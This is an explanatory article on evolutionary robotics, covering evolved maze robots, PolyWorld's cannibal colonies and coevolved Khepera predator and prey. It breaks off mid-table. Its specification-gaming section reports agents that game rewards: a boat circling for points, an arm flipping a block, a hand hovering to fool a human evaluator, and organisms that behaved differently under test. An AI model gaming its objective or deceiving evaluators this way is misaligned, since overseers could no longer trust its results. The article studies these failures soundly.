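# Evolving Predator and Prey Robots, and What the Results Show About AI Systems

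## How a population of robots is made to evolve

In evolutionary robotics, researchers develop robots' control programs, and sometimes their bodies, by copying, randomly altering and selecting them instead of designing them directly. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that an evolutionary process might produce intelligent machines too complicated for a person to design, and the first experiments with autonomous robots followed in the early 1990s. Since then, researchers have evolved wheeled robots and simulated creatures that find food, hunt, flee and, in some experiments, mate. Engineers use the method to look for controllers that nobody would have thought of, and biologists use it to watch evolution happen faster than it does in animals. The experiments also bear on whether the AI systems that companies train, select and deploy come under pressures like those that lead a robot to hunt or hide.

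Evolution has three requirements, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Something must make copies (replication), the copies must differ (variation), and the differences must affect how many further copies each one leaves (differential success). DNA meets these requirements, and a computer can too. In a computer, replication means copying a string of numbers in memory, and variation means changing a few of the numbers at random. Researchers produce differential success in very different ways from one experiment to another.

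### Genomes, controllers and energy

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a maze robot that has nearly all the parts needed for evolution. Its genome is a string of bits that set the connection strengths in its controller, a small neural network with eight input neurons, one for each distance sensor, and two output neurons, one for each wheel. Each connection multiplies a sensor reading by its strength, and the totals arriving at the outputs set the speed and direction of the wheels, without anyone writing a rule such as "slow down near walls". Flipping a bit may make the robot turn left where it used to turn right. Mutation flips bits at random whenever the program copies a genome, and crossover assembles a new genome from pieces of two parents.

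Many experiments add an energy budget. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. Its simulated individuals sit on a grid of 32 by 32 sites and cannot move. At each turn an individual rests, harvests or divides, which uses 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12 units of energy respectively. A harvest takes up to 0.5 units from the individual's own site, which regrows by 0.06 per round. An individual can divide only if it has more than 2 units left after using the 0.12 and a neighbouring site is empty. Parent and child then share the remaining energy. An individual dies if its energy falls to zero, and a few die at random.

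An individual that has exhausted its site and gets one turn per round slowly starves if it harvests every turn, because it collects 0.06 and loses 0.08 each time. If it rests for two turns before each harvest, it collects 0.18, loses a total of 0.16 and survives. These gains and losses therefore favour patience on an exhausted site, although the program has no explicit rule about patience.

A robot's energy is separate from its score, and a robot can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, the simulation in *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (2026) keeps two counters for every agent. One holds energy, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. The other holds fitness, which tracks the agent's progress towards supporting itself.

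### One generation with a written score

An explicit fitness function is a score that the experimenter defines and the program uses to decide which genomes to copy. Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding, where the breeder picks the fastest animals.

In the maze experiment, the program began with 80 random genomes, so the first robots moved without any coordination. It tested each genome in a robot in a looping maze and scored how efficiently the robot got around. The highest-scoring genomes became parents. The program paired them, crossed them over, mutated the results and tested this new generation in the same way. Floreano and his colleagues ran the experiment with three separate populations, and in fewer than 100 generations most of the robots drove without collisions.

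The robots also developed habits that the score did not specify. They were round and could drive in either direction, but the best ones in all three populations drove with their six-sensor side in front, because robots that drove with the two-sensor side in front hit more corners. They also settled at about half their top speed. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot reached the wall before it got the reading that would have made it turn.

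A second experiment with the same robots added a simulated battery that ran flat in 50 cycles of sensing and moving. Each trial lasted 150 cycles, and a black patch in one corner, the "nest", recharged the battery instantly. The score rewarded wheel speed and distance from walls, but not recharging. After 200 generations, the best robots drove around the arena and returned to the nest with roughly 10% of their charge left, staying only long enough to turn round. Floreano and Keller report that the network had come to combine the robot's location with its battery level. Recharging evolved because a robot with a flat battery stops earning points. A score for driving quickly can therefore produce what looks like an urge to stay alive, if the trial lasts longer than the battery.

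The fitness score has to be designed carefully. In *A Framework for Learning Predator-prey Agents from Simulation to Real World*, Chen and Gao (2020) evolved three predators against one prey. The prey's fitness was the average of t/T, where t is the time it survived and T is the 30-second limit. A predator's fitness was the average of 1/d, where d is its final distance from the prey. Moving from 1 metre to 10 centimetres away therefore raises a predator's score from 1 to 10. The same approach would add only 0.9 if the score were a constant minus the distance, and Chen and Gao expected that predators would then collect easy points by loitering near the prey. They also tried giving all three predators a common score, but found that when one hunted very well, the others had little reason to improve. Fitness is even harder to interpret when the opponents also evolve, because it depends on how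 good they have become.

### One generation without a score

*Genesis* (2026) states that nearly all evolutionary computing relies on a fitness function, and describes a platform built to work without one. Under implicit selection, robots leave descendants by surviving and reproducing in their world, and the program never ranks them. PolyWorld, a simulated world whose creatures graze, fight and mate, is a well-known example.

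Physical robots cannot build offspring, so a robot reproduces when its genome takes over another robot's body. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) uses "mating" to mean sending or receiving genetic material, whether or not any offspring result. *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, 2012) describes a minimal version of this process with 100 simulated robots. Each robot runs on one genome for 400 steps while broadcasting it to any robot nearby. It then erases that genome, picks one at random from those it has received, mutates it and starts again. A robot that has received no genomes stands idle until a passing robot supplies one.

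Although each pick is random, selection still occurs because a genome whose robot meets many others is in more lists and so gets more draws. If every robot received every genome, each genome would have the same chance of being picked and the population would merely drift. Bredeche and colleagues faced this problem when they moved to 20 real robots in a small arena, so they capped each robot's list at 17 genomes to preserve some selection.

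For the first 75 generations of the simulation, energy had no effect, and the robots evolved to avoid obstacles without exploring much. After that, each robot used 1 unit of energy per step, gained 100 from each food item and could hold at most 400. A robot that ran out of energy halted and lost its genome. The number of active robots dropped, then recovered as a few suitable genomes spread. The later robots travelled long distances, which kept them out of areas they had already cleared of food, and under some conditions they steered towards food. In 3 of 100 runs, the population died out completely. On average, the surviving robots gained about as much energy as they used, probably because collecting more than they needed left less time to meet other robots.

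In another test, the team gave the robots a "sun", an object that they could sense but that supplied nothing. The team classified a sample of runs and found that the robots had converged on moving towards the sun in 59% of them, and in 85% of those with 50 or more robots. Robots spread their genomes by meeting, and a landmark that they could all sense was a good place to meet.

### A worked example

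In an invented example, ten grazers of type A and ten of type B live in a world where food never runs short. When a grazer has stored 100 units of energy, it uses them all to make a copy of itself, and both then start from zero. Type A gains a net 2 units per step, so its numbers double every 50 steps. Type B gains 2.5 and doubles every 40. A second world is the same except that it has a predator that can catch only type B and kills half of the type B grazers every 100 steps.

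| Step | Type A | Type B, no predator | B's share | Type B, with predator | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 200 | 160 | 320 | 67% | 80 | 33% |
| 400 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 80% | 640 | 20% |

Over 400 steps, A doubles 8 times and B doubles 10 times, so without the predator B would end up with four times A's numbers. The predator halves B's numbers four times in that period, which leaves A with four times B's numbers instead. One halving every 200 steps would make the two equal, and if the predator came less often than that, B would still win.

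The arithmetic is the same however B gets its extra half unit. B might chew more efficiently or raid the stores of a third animal. Raiders take over if raiding brings in half a unit and has no drawbacks, but they dwindle if it also gets half of them killed every 100 steps. Which traits spread depends on the rules of the world, and raiding can spread without a general tendency to aggression.

In a real experiment described by Floreano and Keller, the same kind of robot likewise evolved to be selfish or helpful, depending on the tokens available and how closely related its group was. Groups of ten small robots scored points by pushing tokens to a white wall. A large token took at least two robots to push and gave every robot in the group one point, while a small token gave one point to the robot that pushed it. With only large tokens in the arena, cooperation evolved in all 20 repetitions.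 With both kinds present, groups of unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while groups of genetically identical robots mostly pushed large ones, even though this lowered their own scores.

### Evolution, learning and gradient training

Evolution changes genomes from one generation to the next. Learning changes a controller while its owner is alive. Wu and colleagues keep the two apart by giving each individual two tables of numbers, one inherited and one for its lifetime. Both hold a value for each action in each situation, and at birth the second is a copy of the first. After every action the individual adjusts the relevant lifetime value by a fifth of the gap between it and the reward just received:

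new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

The reward here is the change in energy, plus a bonus for a birth and minus a penalty for starving. It differs from evolutionary success. Wu and colleagues point out that a division can earn the parent a good reward even when constant dividing harms the population.

The designer chooses what happens to learned values at reproduction. Under Darwinian inheritance (also called Baldwinian), the program discards them, and the child starts from the genome its parent was born with, apart from mutation. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the program writes them into the genome. Learning can steer evolution even under Darwinian inheritance. In the chess-playing programs of *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), offspring inherit nothing that a parent learned, but genomes that learn faster reproduce more. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. The benefit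 of Lamarckian inheritance seems to depend on the set-up. It made little difference in the benchmarks of *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), but it helped populations fill the grid sooner in the grid world of Wu and colleagues.

Most neural networks in use today come from gradient training, which adjusts a single network instead of selecting and reproducing members of a population. A program runs the network on examples, measures its error, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each connection's weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats these steps many times.

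Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer for each step. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The formal goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning has become the dominant way of fine-tuning large language models, as Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They also show that there is no sharp boundary between it and evolution. Their alternative, evolution strategies, tests a population of slightly altered copies of a model and moves the model's parameters towards the changes that scored well. It worked on language models with billions of parameters. A person still defines the score, though, and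 the copies do not have to feed themselves.

### Simulated and physical robots

A simulator can run thousands of trials faster than real time. A physical robot can complete perhaps a few hundred before time runs out or the hardware fails, according to the review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015). Most evolution therefore happens in simulation, and researchers then transfer the best controllers to physical robots. The review also reports that controllers evolved in simulation usually fail on the real robot.

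The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, the difference between one controller's scores in simulation and in reality. Simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, simplify friction and contact, and rarely model the drop in a battery's voltage under load. Selection makes these errors more harmful than random noise would be. If a flaw in the simulated physics lets a robot score higher, genomes that benefit from it will spread, and the resulting skill will work only in that simulation.

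Even a move between two simulators can break a behaviour. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) took the controllers of two robots that had evolved in a two-dimensional world to search for food and signal to each other, and put them unchanged into a three-dimensional world with friction and inertia. In an early version of the new world, the robots kept rolling forward as they turned, instead of rotating in place as before, and slid along the walls. After he corrected this and two other problems in the connection between controller and body, one robot reached the food in 1 of 30 trials and the other in none. He gives no matching success rate for the two-dimensional world, so it is hard to say how much ability the move destroyed.

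To make up for a simulator's errors, researchers add noise to whatever it models badly, test each genome in several environments, or alternate simulated trials with real ones. These methods can work very well. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drone controllers, trained partly in simulation, that beat human champions at racing. Researchers can also run evolution on the robots themselves, as Bredeche and colleagues did with their 20 robots. The infrared sensors were nearly useless, partly because the robots' bodies were almost transparent, yet robots that followed the sun still came to dominate.

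### What a result can support

An evolved behaviour might support three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour can arise, and one run is enough to support it. *Evolutionary Robotics* states that from anything that happens only once, a researcher may conclude only that "it is possible to obtain this result".

A stronger claim is that the behaviour tends to arise under stated conditions. This takes repeated runs from different random starts, and a comparison in which the supposed cause is missing. The token experiment supports such a claim because it was repeated 20 times and the behaviour changed when the rules changed. The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of runs. When Wu and colleagues passed learned preferences on to offspring, the population filled the grid in 20 of 20 runs. It did so in only 2 of 20 runs under a crude control,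 which scattered random changes of the same size across the whole genome. A better control randomised the preferences but kept the changes in the situations where learning had occurred, and the population then filled the grid in 18 of 20 runs, though more slowly. Repeated runs can also show that no method wins consistently. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) compared evolution, reinforcement learning and a mixture of the two over 50,000 generations, with three runs per condition. The versions that included reinforcement learning scored higher in training, but when the saved controllers competed six at a time, the winner varied with the training run and the surroundings.

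The strongest claim is that the behaviour will arise in a different kind of system, such as an animal or a language model. More runs of the same simulation cannot establish this, because it depends on whether the new system shares the features that produced the behaviour in the old one. Researchers can check a simulated robot directly by building it and watching it. For a language model, they must identify what copies the model, what varies between the copies, and whether the versions that people keep are the ones that behave like a successful predator or prey.

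## PolyWorld: simulated creatures that graze, fight and mate

Larry Yaeger wrote PolyWorld at Apple in the early 1990s to see whether simulated creatures could evolve recognisable survival strategies that nobody had programmed. He also hoped that evolving nervous systems in an ecology would lead towards artificial intelligence, since natural intelligence arose that way. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes a flat world where food grows at random spots and creatures eat it, mate and attack one another. The program may at first use an explicit fitness function to choose which creatures to breed, until the creatures have enough offspring to sustain the population. After that, selection depends on which creatures survive and reproduce.

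### Bodies, brains and eyes

Each gene is a string of 8 bits and so has 256 possible values. Nearly every gene sets one trait somewhere between a minimum and a maximum that the experimenter chooses. For size, the rule is:

size = minimum size + (gene value ÷ 255) × (maximum size − minimum size)

Eight genes describe the body and its reproduction: size, strength, top speed, the amount of green in the creature's colour, mutation rate, number of crossover points, lifespan, and the share of its energy that a parent passes to a child. All the other genes describe the brain.

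In early versions, the genome listed the strength of every connection, which took 40,000 genes for 200 neurons. Yaeger later replaced this list with genes that set the number of groups of neurons, how many neurons in each group excite or inhibit others, how dense and orderly the connections between groups are, and how fast those connections learn. A brain of up to 185 neurons needs 2,146 of these genes.

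The connections start with random strengths. Before birth, the program feeds the brain random noise in place of vision, and throughout life the strengths change by Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at its two ends are active together:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (activity of receiver − 0.5) × (activity of sender − 0.5)

Activity runs from 0 to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, activities of 0.9 and 0.8 add 0.012 to the connection's strength, while activities of 0.9 and 0.2 subtract 0.012. Unlike Wu and colleagues' learning rule, this one contains no reward, so gaining energy from an action does not teach a creature to repeat it. Whether learning helps depends on the wiring plan, which evolves. Children inherit the plan but nothing their parents learned.

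To give each creature vision, the program draws the world from its position as a 22-by-22-pixel picture and keeps a single row from just above the middle. Creatures move only along the ground, so Yaeger judged that they lose little by seeing only a strip. Each creature has between 1 and 16 neurons for each of red, green and blue in the strip, and its genome sets the three numbers separately. Food is green, and a creature turns redder as its fighting neuron becomes more active and bluer as its mating neuron does. The brain also receives the creature's current energy level and a random number.

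Seven output neurons control everything a creature does: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, focusing (which narrows or widens the field of view) and lighting (which brightens a patch on its front). To eat, a creature must overlap a piece of food. Mating requires two overlapping creatures whose mating neurons are both active enough, but one creature can attack another without matching activity in the other. Yaeger built fighting in from the beginning, so evolution could only affect when and how hard creatures attacked.

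### The cost of living and the profit in killing

At every time step, each creature pays:

energy used = strength × (cost of actions + cost of brain + fixed cost)

Every action, even eating, uses energy equal to the activity of its neuron multiplied by a rate that the experimenter sets. A brain with more neurons and connections uses more energy. Strength typically ranges from 0.5 to 2, so the strongest creature uses four times as much energy as the weakest for the same behaviour. Larger creatures use more energy to move and turn, but they can store more and do better in fights. Yaeger intended these trade-offs to allow both small creatures that use little energy and large, strong predators.

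The energy a victim loses in a fight depends on the product of the attacker's strength, size, energy and fighting-neuron activity. Killing is worthwhile because every creature has two energy stores, health-energy and food-value-energy. Eating fills both and ordinary activity drains both, but an attack drains only health-energy. When a creature's health-energy reaches zero, it dies and its body becomes a piece of food containing whatever food-value-energy is left.

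Suppose a creature has 60 units of health-energy and 80 of food-value-energy, and an attacker removes 20 units of health-energy per step. Ignoring the energy the victim itself uses, the victim dies after three steps and leaves 80 units of food. If creatures had only one energy store, the attacker would have destroyed the food by killing the victim. A creature that starves without having been in a fight leaves very little food, because it has emptied both stores together.

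### From a written score to survival

Random brains seldom produce creatures that can feed themselves and find mates, so a population may die out before selection can improve it much. Yaeger therefore had the program keep a minimum number of creatures alive. When deaths took the population below that number, the program added either a random creature, a child of two creatures from a table of top scorers, or, rarely, a copy of the best creature so far. Creatures scored points for eating, mating, moving, living out a full lifespan and dying with energy left. Yaeger calls the score ad hoc, and the experimenter could change the weight of each part.

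Yaeger counted a simulation as successful once births alone replaced the dead. After that the program created no more creatures, and, in his words, there was "no fitness function except survival". Some simulations reached this point from the first random population, without ever using the fitness score, while others never reached it. The larger simulations held just over 300 creatures and took about 13 seconds per time step, which allowed some 500 generations in a week.

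The early score could still have a lasting effect, because the first self-sustaining creatures might descend from creatures selected for high scores. Later versions removed this possibility. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) reduced the energy creatures needed to live when the population fell and increased it when the population rose, so that the program no longer had to breed replacements. They still computed the score, but only for information. They also dropped a "smite" function, which took effect when the population reached its upper limit, because they feared that it allowed the score to influence selection again.

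The upper limit on population itself created selection pressure. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (Griffith and Yaeger, 2011) gives the limit as 300 creatures and explains that it saves computing time. In the original program, no creature could be born while the world was full, so a group that multiplied quickly could fill it and leave no room for the offspring of others.

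### What evolved

Yaeger uses "species" for creatures that share a distinctive way of behaving. He did not measure the genetic differences between them. The frequencies below come from his 1994 paper and his later web page *Polyworld Movies*.

| Behaviour | What the creatures did | How often Yaeger saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Joggers | Ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate | Several simulations, including the first successful one |
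| Indolent cannibals | Stayed in dense clumps, where they mated, fought and ate the dead | For a while the only populations he got; later, occasional clusters |
| Edge runners | Ran round and round the edge of the world | Several simulations |
| Dervishes | Turned constantly, which kept them away from deadly edges | Several simulations according to the paper; one world according to the web page |
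| Visual response, fleeing, fighting back | Sped up at the sight of something, or sped up or fought when attacked | Several simulations |
| Grazing | Slowed down on reaching food | A few instances |
| Foraging and following | Circled food while eating it; trailed other creatures, sometimes in swarms | One simulation, in tens or hundreds of creatures |

The joggers' world had no barriers and plenty of food, and a creature that left one side came back on the other, so running in a straight line brought it to enough food and mates. The start-up score also gave points for moving, eating and mating, so it may have helped to produce the joggers if their population went through the scored stage.

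Edge runners succeeded only when many creatures ran along the same edge. Some died on the way and left food for the rest, and a runner could meet a mate by changing speed, turning back or stopping. In one recording they multiplied until they reached the population limit. A later mutation made them run for most of their lives, then stop and produce three or four offspring with passing runners.

The dervishes lived in a world with open edges, where a creature that crossed the boundary died at once. Turning in circles kept them from crossing it and still brought them into contact with food and each other. Their level of fighting, shown by how red they were, kept changing. Whole groups turned redder or less red together, and the changes spread from gaps in the barriers where neighbouring groups mixed. Yaeger compared this to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating with those who cooperate and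 retaliating against those who do not. He based the comparison on the spreading colour changes and had not worked out what individual creatures were responding to.

None of the species Yaeger names lived by hunting another species. Attackers and the creatures they killed usually belonged to the same population, and any creature could be either. A creature that fled or fought back was therefore dealing with its neighbours, much as the cannibals were.

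### How firm the observations are

Taylor's review of such simulations, *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014), describes Yaeger's account as qualitative. Yaeger likewise writes that his graphs and displays served more to build intuition than to support detailed measurement. He reports only successful simulations and doesn't say how many failed. He also kept changing the program, and he admits that even he would find it hard to reproduce many of the early results exactly.

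The names of the behaviours are interpretations too. "Fleeing" means that a creature sped up when attacked. "Flocking" describes small swarms that stayed together, and Yaeger points out that an attraction to bright or moving objects would be enough to produce them. He had not yet analysed the brains of those creatures. His observations support the claim that such behaviour can arise in a world like this, but they give only a rough idea of how often or under which conditions.

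According to his project page, *Polyworld*, Yaeger returned to PolyWorld at Indiana University, where he and others modernised the code. The later experiments have proper controls. Yaeger and colleagues ran ten simulations with natural selection and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then reran each one from the same start, with births and deaths at the same times, but had the program pick the parents and the dead at random. The population therefore rose and fell exactly as before, but the creatures' behaviour no longer affected which of them reproduced.

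In each run, Yaeger and colleagues measured the complexity of the brains, roughly how far the neurons both specialised and worked together. For about the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose significantly faster under natural selection than in the random runs. It then levelled off under selection, and by step 8,000 the random runs had significantly more complex brains. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that selection first favoured more complex brains and then kept a design that was good enough. Three of the ten populations rose to a higher level late in the run, apparently after a better behaviour had spread. These results are much stronger evidence than the early sightings that selection shapes brains in PolyWorld, but they don't show how often fleeing or killing would evolve.

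Taylor also points out in his review that creatures could never gain an eighth action or a new sense, so every interaction had to come from the original set. Populations were small, too. Taylor cites surveys of wild species that put the median population needed for survival at about 5,000, and notes that animals high in a food chain need many more below them. He warns against applying such figures directly to virtual worlds, but a few hundred creatures may have been too few to support a separate species of hunters.

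### The indolent cannibals and the free newborns

In the early versions of PolyWorld, parents lost no energy when they had a child. The program gave each newborn a good supply, so every birth added energy to the world. Yaeger had created this source by accident; he intended creatures to get their energy from food, either directly or by eating others that had eaten it.

In an invented example, two parents have 100 and 50 units of energy, with a single store each to keep the sums simple. Together they use 15 units to mate, kill the child and eat it.

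| | Newborn is free | Parents pay |
|---|---|---|
| Parents before the birth | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Newborn receives | 50 from nowhere | 30% of 100 and 20% of 50, which makes 40 |
| Total just after the birth | 200 | 150 |
| Total after the parents eat the child | 185 | 135 |

If parents don't have to supply a newborn's energy, they gain 35 units each time and can repeat the cycle without leaving home. If they do, they lose 15 units each time and must find food elsewhere. Yaeger made the second rule permanent and let the genome set the fraction of energy that each parent gives.

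The new rule stopped births from creating energy, but some killings could still yield a net gain. In the right-hand column, the poorer parent contributed only 10 units. If it ate the whole child, it would get back 40 and end up with more energy than it started with, even after subtracting all 15 units spent. The other parent would bear the loss. A neighbour that ate the child would gain even more, because it had contributed nothing.

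Giving newborns energy that their parents didn't have to supply also helped creatures that didn't eat others. Suppose that a newborn starts with 50 units of energy, uses 0.2 per time step and can mate from step 100. It can live for 250 steps without eating, which leaves it 150 steps in which to breed. If each pair has at least two children in that time, the family can continue indefinitely on its newborns' starting energy, so the best strategy is to stay near potential mates.

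Parents that ate all their children would leave no descendants, so the habit would disappear. The colonies could persist only because enough of the young survived to breed.

### What the creatures gained, and how the story changed

Yaeger tested whether the colonies depended on eating the dead. He removed the food that a body normally leaves behind, and colonies of the same kind still emerged. In the 1994 paper, he concludes that their main advantage was having mates close at hand and that the food from cannibalism was secondary. He describes creatures that stayed near their parents and offspring and ate those that died. He calls the early births, which took no energy from the parents, an essentially free energy source, but he does not single out children as the food.

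The journalist Steven Levy had earlier described the same mixture of mating, fighting and eating in *Artificial Life* (1992). The creatures in his "cannibal cult" form clumps where they can do all three without moving.

Later accounts focus on the creatures eating their offspring. In an undated article for NASW, the US National Association of Science Writers, Janelle Weaver quotes Virgil Griffith, one of Yaeger's co-authors, as saying they were "constantly eating their own children". He called this an immensely successful way of exploiting a bug. The article also credits Griffith with creating the program, but the announcement of his talk at Google, Griffith (2007), *Polyworld*, calls it Yaeger's brainchild.

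The story reached AI safety researchers through *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind compiled from earlier collections and readers' contributions. A copy of the list attributes the entry "Indolent Cannibals" to an anonymous contributor. The entry correctly reports that survival required energy but giving birth did not. It then describes a species that hardly moved and mostly mated, "in order to produce new children which could be eaten". It adds that children who were not eaten could become mates and produce more children to eat. The entry cites Yaeger's paper but also links to a point half an hour into Griffith's Google talk, which may be the source of its emphasis on children.

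The phrase "in order to" reverses Yaeger's finding. He concluded that the creatures stayed together chiefly because it helped them mate, but according to the entry they mated to get food. A creature in the simulation did not need to foresee that a child would become a meal. A brain that kept a creature in a crowd, with its mating, fighting and eating neurons all active, would produce the whole pattern.

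The list is only partly at fault, because Yaeger's own accounts are inconsistent. On *Polyworld Movies*, he writes that the free energy made children "an excellent energy source" and that the creatures had no reason to leave home, but in the same paragraph he says they were really more like "lazy, umm, maters". He also writes there that the static colonies never came back once having a child took energy from the parents. The paper, however, reports that the colonies occasionally reappeared near the corners of the world, where clumsy creatures tended to get stuck, and that some of these colonies lasted quite a long time.

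The two explanations are partly compatible. The test without carcasses shows that colonies could form when creatures could not eat each other, but not how much of their energy came from eating children when they could. Yaeger also does not say whether parents gave up energy to their offspring during that test. If they did not, newborns still brought new energy into the colony, and the test removed only one way of using it. To separate the effects, he would have needed runs in which parents did and did not give up energy at birth, each with and without edible carcasses, and a record of who ate whom.

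The safest reading of Yaeger's reports is that creatures could easily live in crowds because births took no energy from the parents, that having mates nearby was enough to make the crowds form, and that creatures in them also killed and ate one another, including their young. His reports don't support the stronger claim that they lived mainly on their children.

### Specification gaming

Krakovna's list collects cases in which a system satisfies the stated rules or score in a way the designer did not intend. Researchers now apply the term "specification gaming" to systems ranging from evolved creatures to large language models. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by April 2020, and they distinguished several causes in *Specification gaming* (2020).

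Sometimes the designer rewards a step toward the goal. In a boat-racing game, an agent received points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In other cases, the designer defines the goal too loosely. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Having people judge the results does not remove the problem. One simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made it look to the human evaluator as though it had grasped the object.

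Simulator errors are another cause, and the cannibals most closely resemble the cases they produced. The list has several others in which energy came from nowhere. Some of the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 clapped their body parts together because a fault in the collision rules gave them free energy. Soft-bodied simulated robots sank into the floor between time steps and used the force that pushed them out again. The programmer of a game about evolving creatures had to remove a strategy in which the creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves.

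Krakovna and colleagues argue that these software faults have counterparts outside a computer, because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, and designers make those about the real world too. For example, someone building a traffic management system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. The researchers also argue that the problem grows as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

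The list is evidence that such failures occur in many kinds of system, from boat-racing agents to digital organisms that changed their behaviour under test. It can't be used to estimate how common they are, because people submit striking cases and leave out simulations in which the creatures ate the food as intended.

The cannibals belong on the list only if "specification" is read broadly. A self-sustaining population in PolyWorld has no score to maximise, and Yaeger had not given the creatures a task they could appear to complete without doing it. But Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of environment as part of the specification, and the case fits that reading. Yaeger had set up the energy rules hoping for complex survival strategies. For a time he got only motionless clumps, and he writes that this began to worry him.

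A later experiment in the same simulator is a much clearer case. Yaeger and colleagues tried to speed up the evolution of complex brains by using their measure of neural complexity as the fitness function. The score rose to about 0.9, roughly three times the level in their runs with natural selection. But the creatures consistently spun on the spot, probably because spinning gave their eyes a stream of input that raised the score. In a version where food kept appearing in different places, they never took much notice of the food.

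## Khepera robots: a predator species and a prey species evolved against each other

In PolyWorld, any creature could be predator or prey. In the late 1990s, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano separated the two roles by evolving one population of Khepera robots that could only hunt and another that could only escape. Kheperas are miniature robots that drive on two wheels.

Two populations coevolve when each one's evolution changes what succeeds in the other. This may lead to an arms race, in which both sides become better against past opponents as well as present ones. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs listed other possible outcomes. One side may die out, one or both may settle on a solution they cannot easily improve, or the two may cycle endlessly.

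### Two unequal bodies and one rule

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano gave each species a different advantage. Only the predator had a camera, with a 36-degree field of view, but the prey could drive twice as fast, at up to 160 millimetres per second compared with the predator's 80. Both had eight infrared sensors, six in front and two behind, with a range of 3 to 4 centimetres. They met in a square arena with high white walls, each 47 centimetres long. The prey carried a black knob, so a predator facing it always saw a dark spot on a white background.

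The controllers were very simple. The predator's view had five sectors, each with its own input neuron, which switched on when that sector contained the darkest point. As in the maze robot, the inputs fed straight into one output neuron for each wheel. The genome encoded each connection strength or threshold in 8 bits. A predator had 32 of these numbers (256 bits) and a prey had 22 (176 bits).

Each population held 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations. Every robot fought ten contests, against the best opponents of the ten previous generations. The two robots started half the arena's width apart, facing in random directions. A contest ended when the predator touched the prey, or after 500 steps, about 50 seconds. A catch gave the predator 1 point and the prey 0, and an escape gave the prey 1 point and the predator 0. The best 20 robots in each population each had five offspring, with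 a 2% chance of mutation per bit. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times from different random genomes, in a simulator that they had tested extensively against real Kheperas.

The Khepera experiment lacked much of what made PolyWorld an ecology. The arena had no food, the robots had no energy budget, and nothing reproduced inside the world. A predator that touched its prey gained a point but no energy. The program did all the copying, according to an explicit fitness function, so the experiment can show how chasing and escaping evolve but not whether hunger would lead a robot to hunt.

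### Why the scores can mislead

In the maze experiment described earlier, a rising score meant better driving because the maze stayed the same. A predator's score, however, also depends on the prey it meets. Suppose that predators catch half their prey at both generation 20 and generation 80. Both species may have stayed the same, improved greatly, or got worse. A rise to 70% would also be ambiguous, because it could come from better predators or from prey that had lost the ability to dodge.

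Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada studied it by reducing the prey's genome to the plus or minus signs of its 22 numbers and testing all 4,194,304 possible prey against nine predators from different generations. Some groups of similar prey did well against one generation's predator but lost that advantage against another's. The average prey did worse as the early predators improved, but every group contained a few prey with a perfect score.

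Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who had simulated pursuit and evasion a few years earlier, found a way to measure progress despite this effect. They tested the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano added the opponents of later generations and called the test the Master Tournament. The best predator of each generation meets the best prey of all 100 generations in its run, and vice versa, so every generation of a species faces the same opponents. In a perfect arms race, a predator would beat all prey from earlier generations and lose to all prey from later ones, and both species' scores would rise with each generation.

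### The four-step cycle

The average Master Tournament scores over the ten runs did not rise. Within a single run, both species sometimes improved for a while before their performance suddenly dropped. Later robots could lose to opponents from much earlier generations.

Nolfi and Floreano found the reason by watching the champions. In every run, the predators kept returning to two kinds of strategy, which the researchers labelled A1 and A2, and the prey kept returning to two others, B1 and B2.

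| Change | What the robots do now | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
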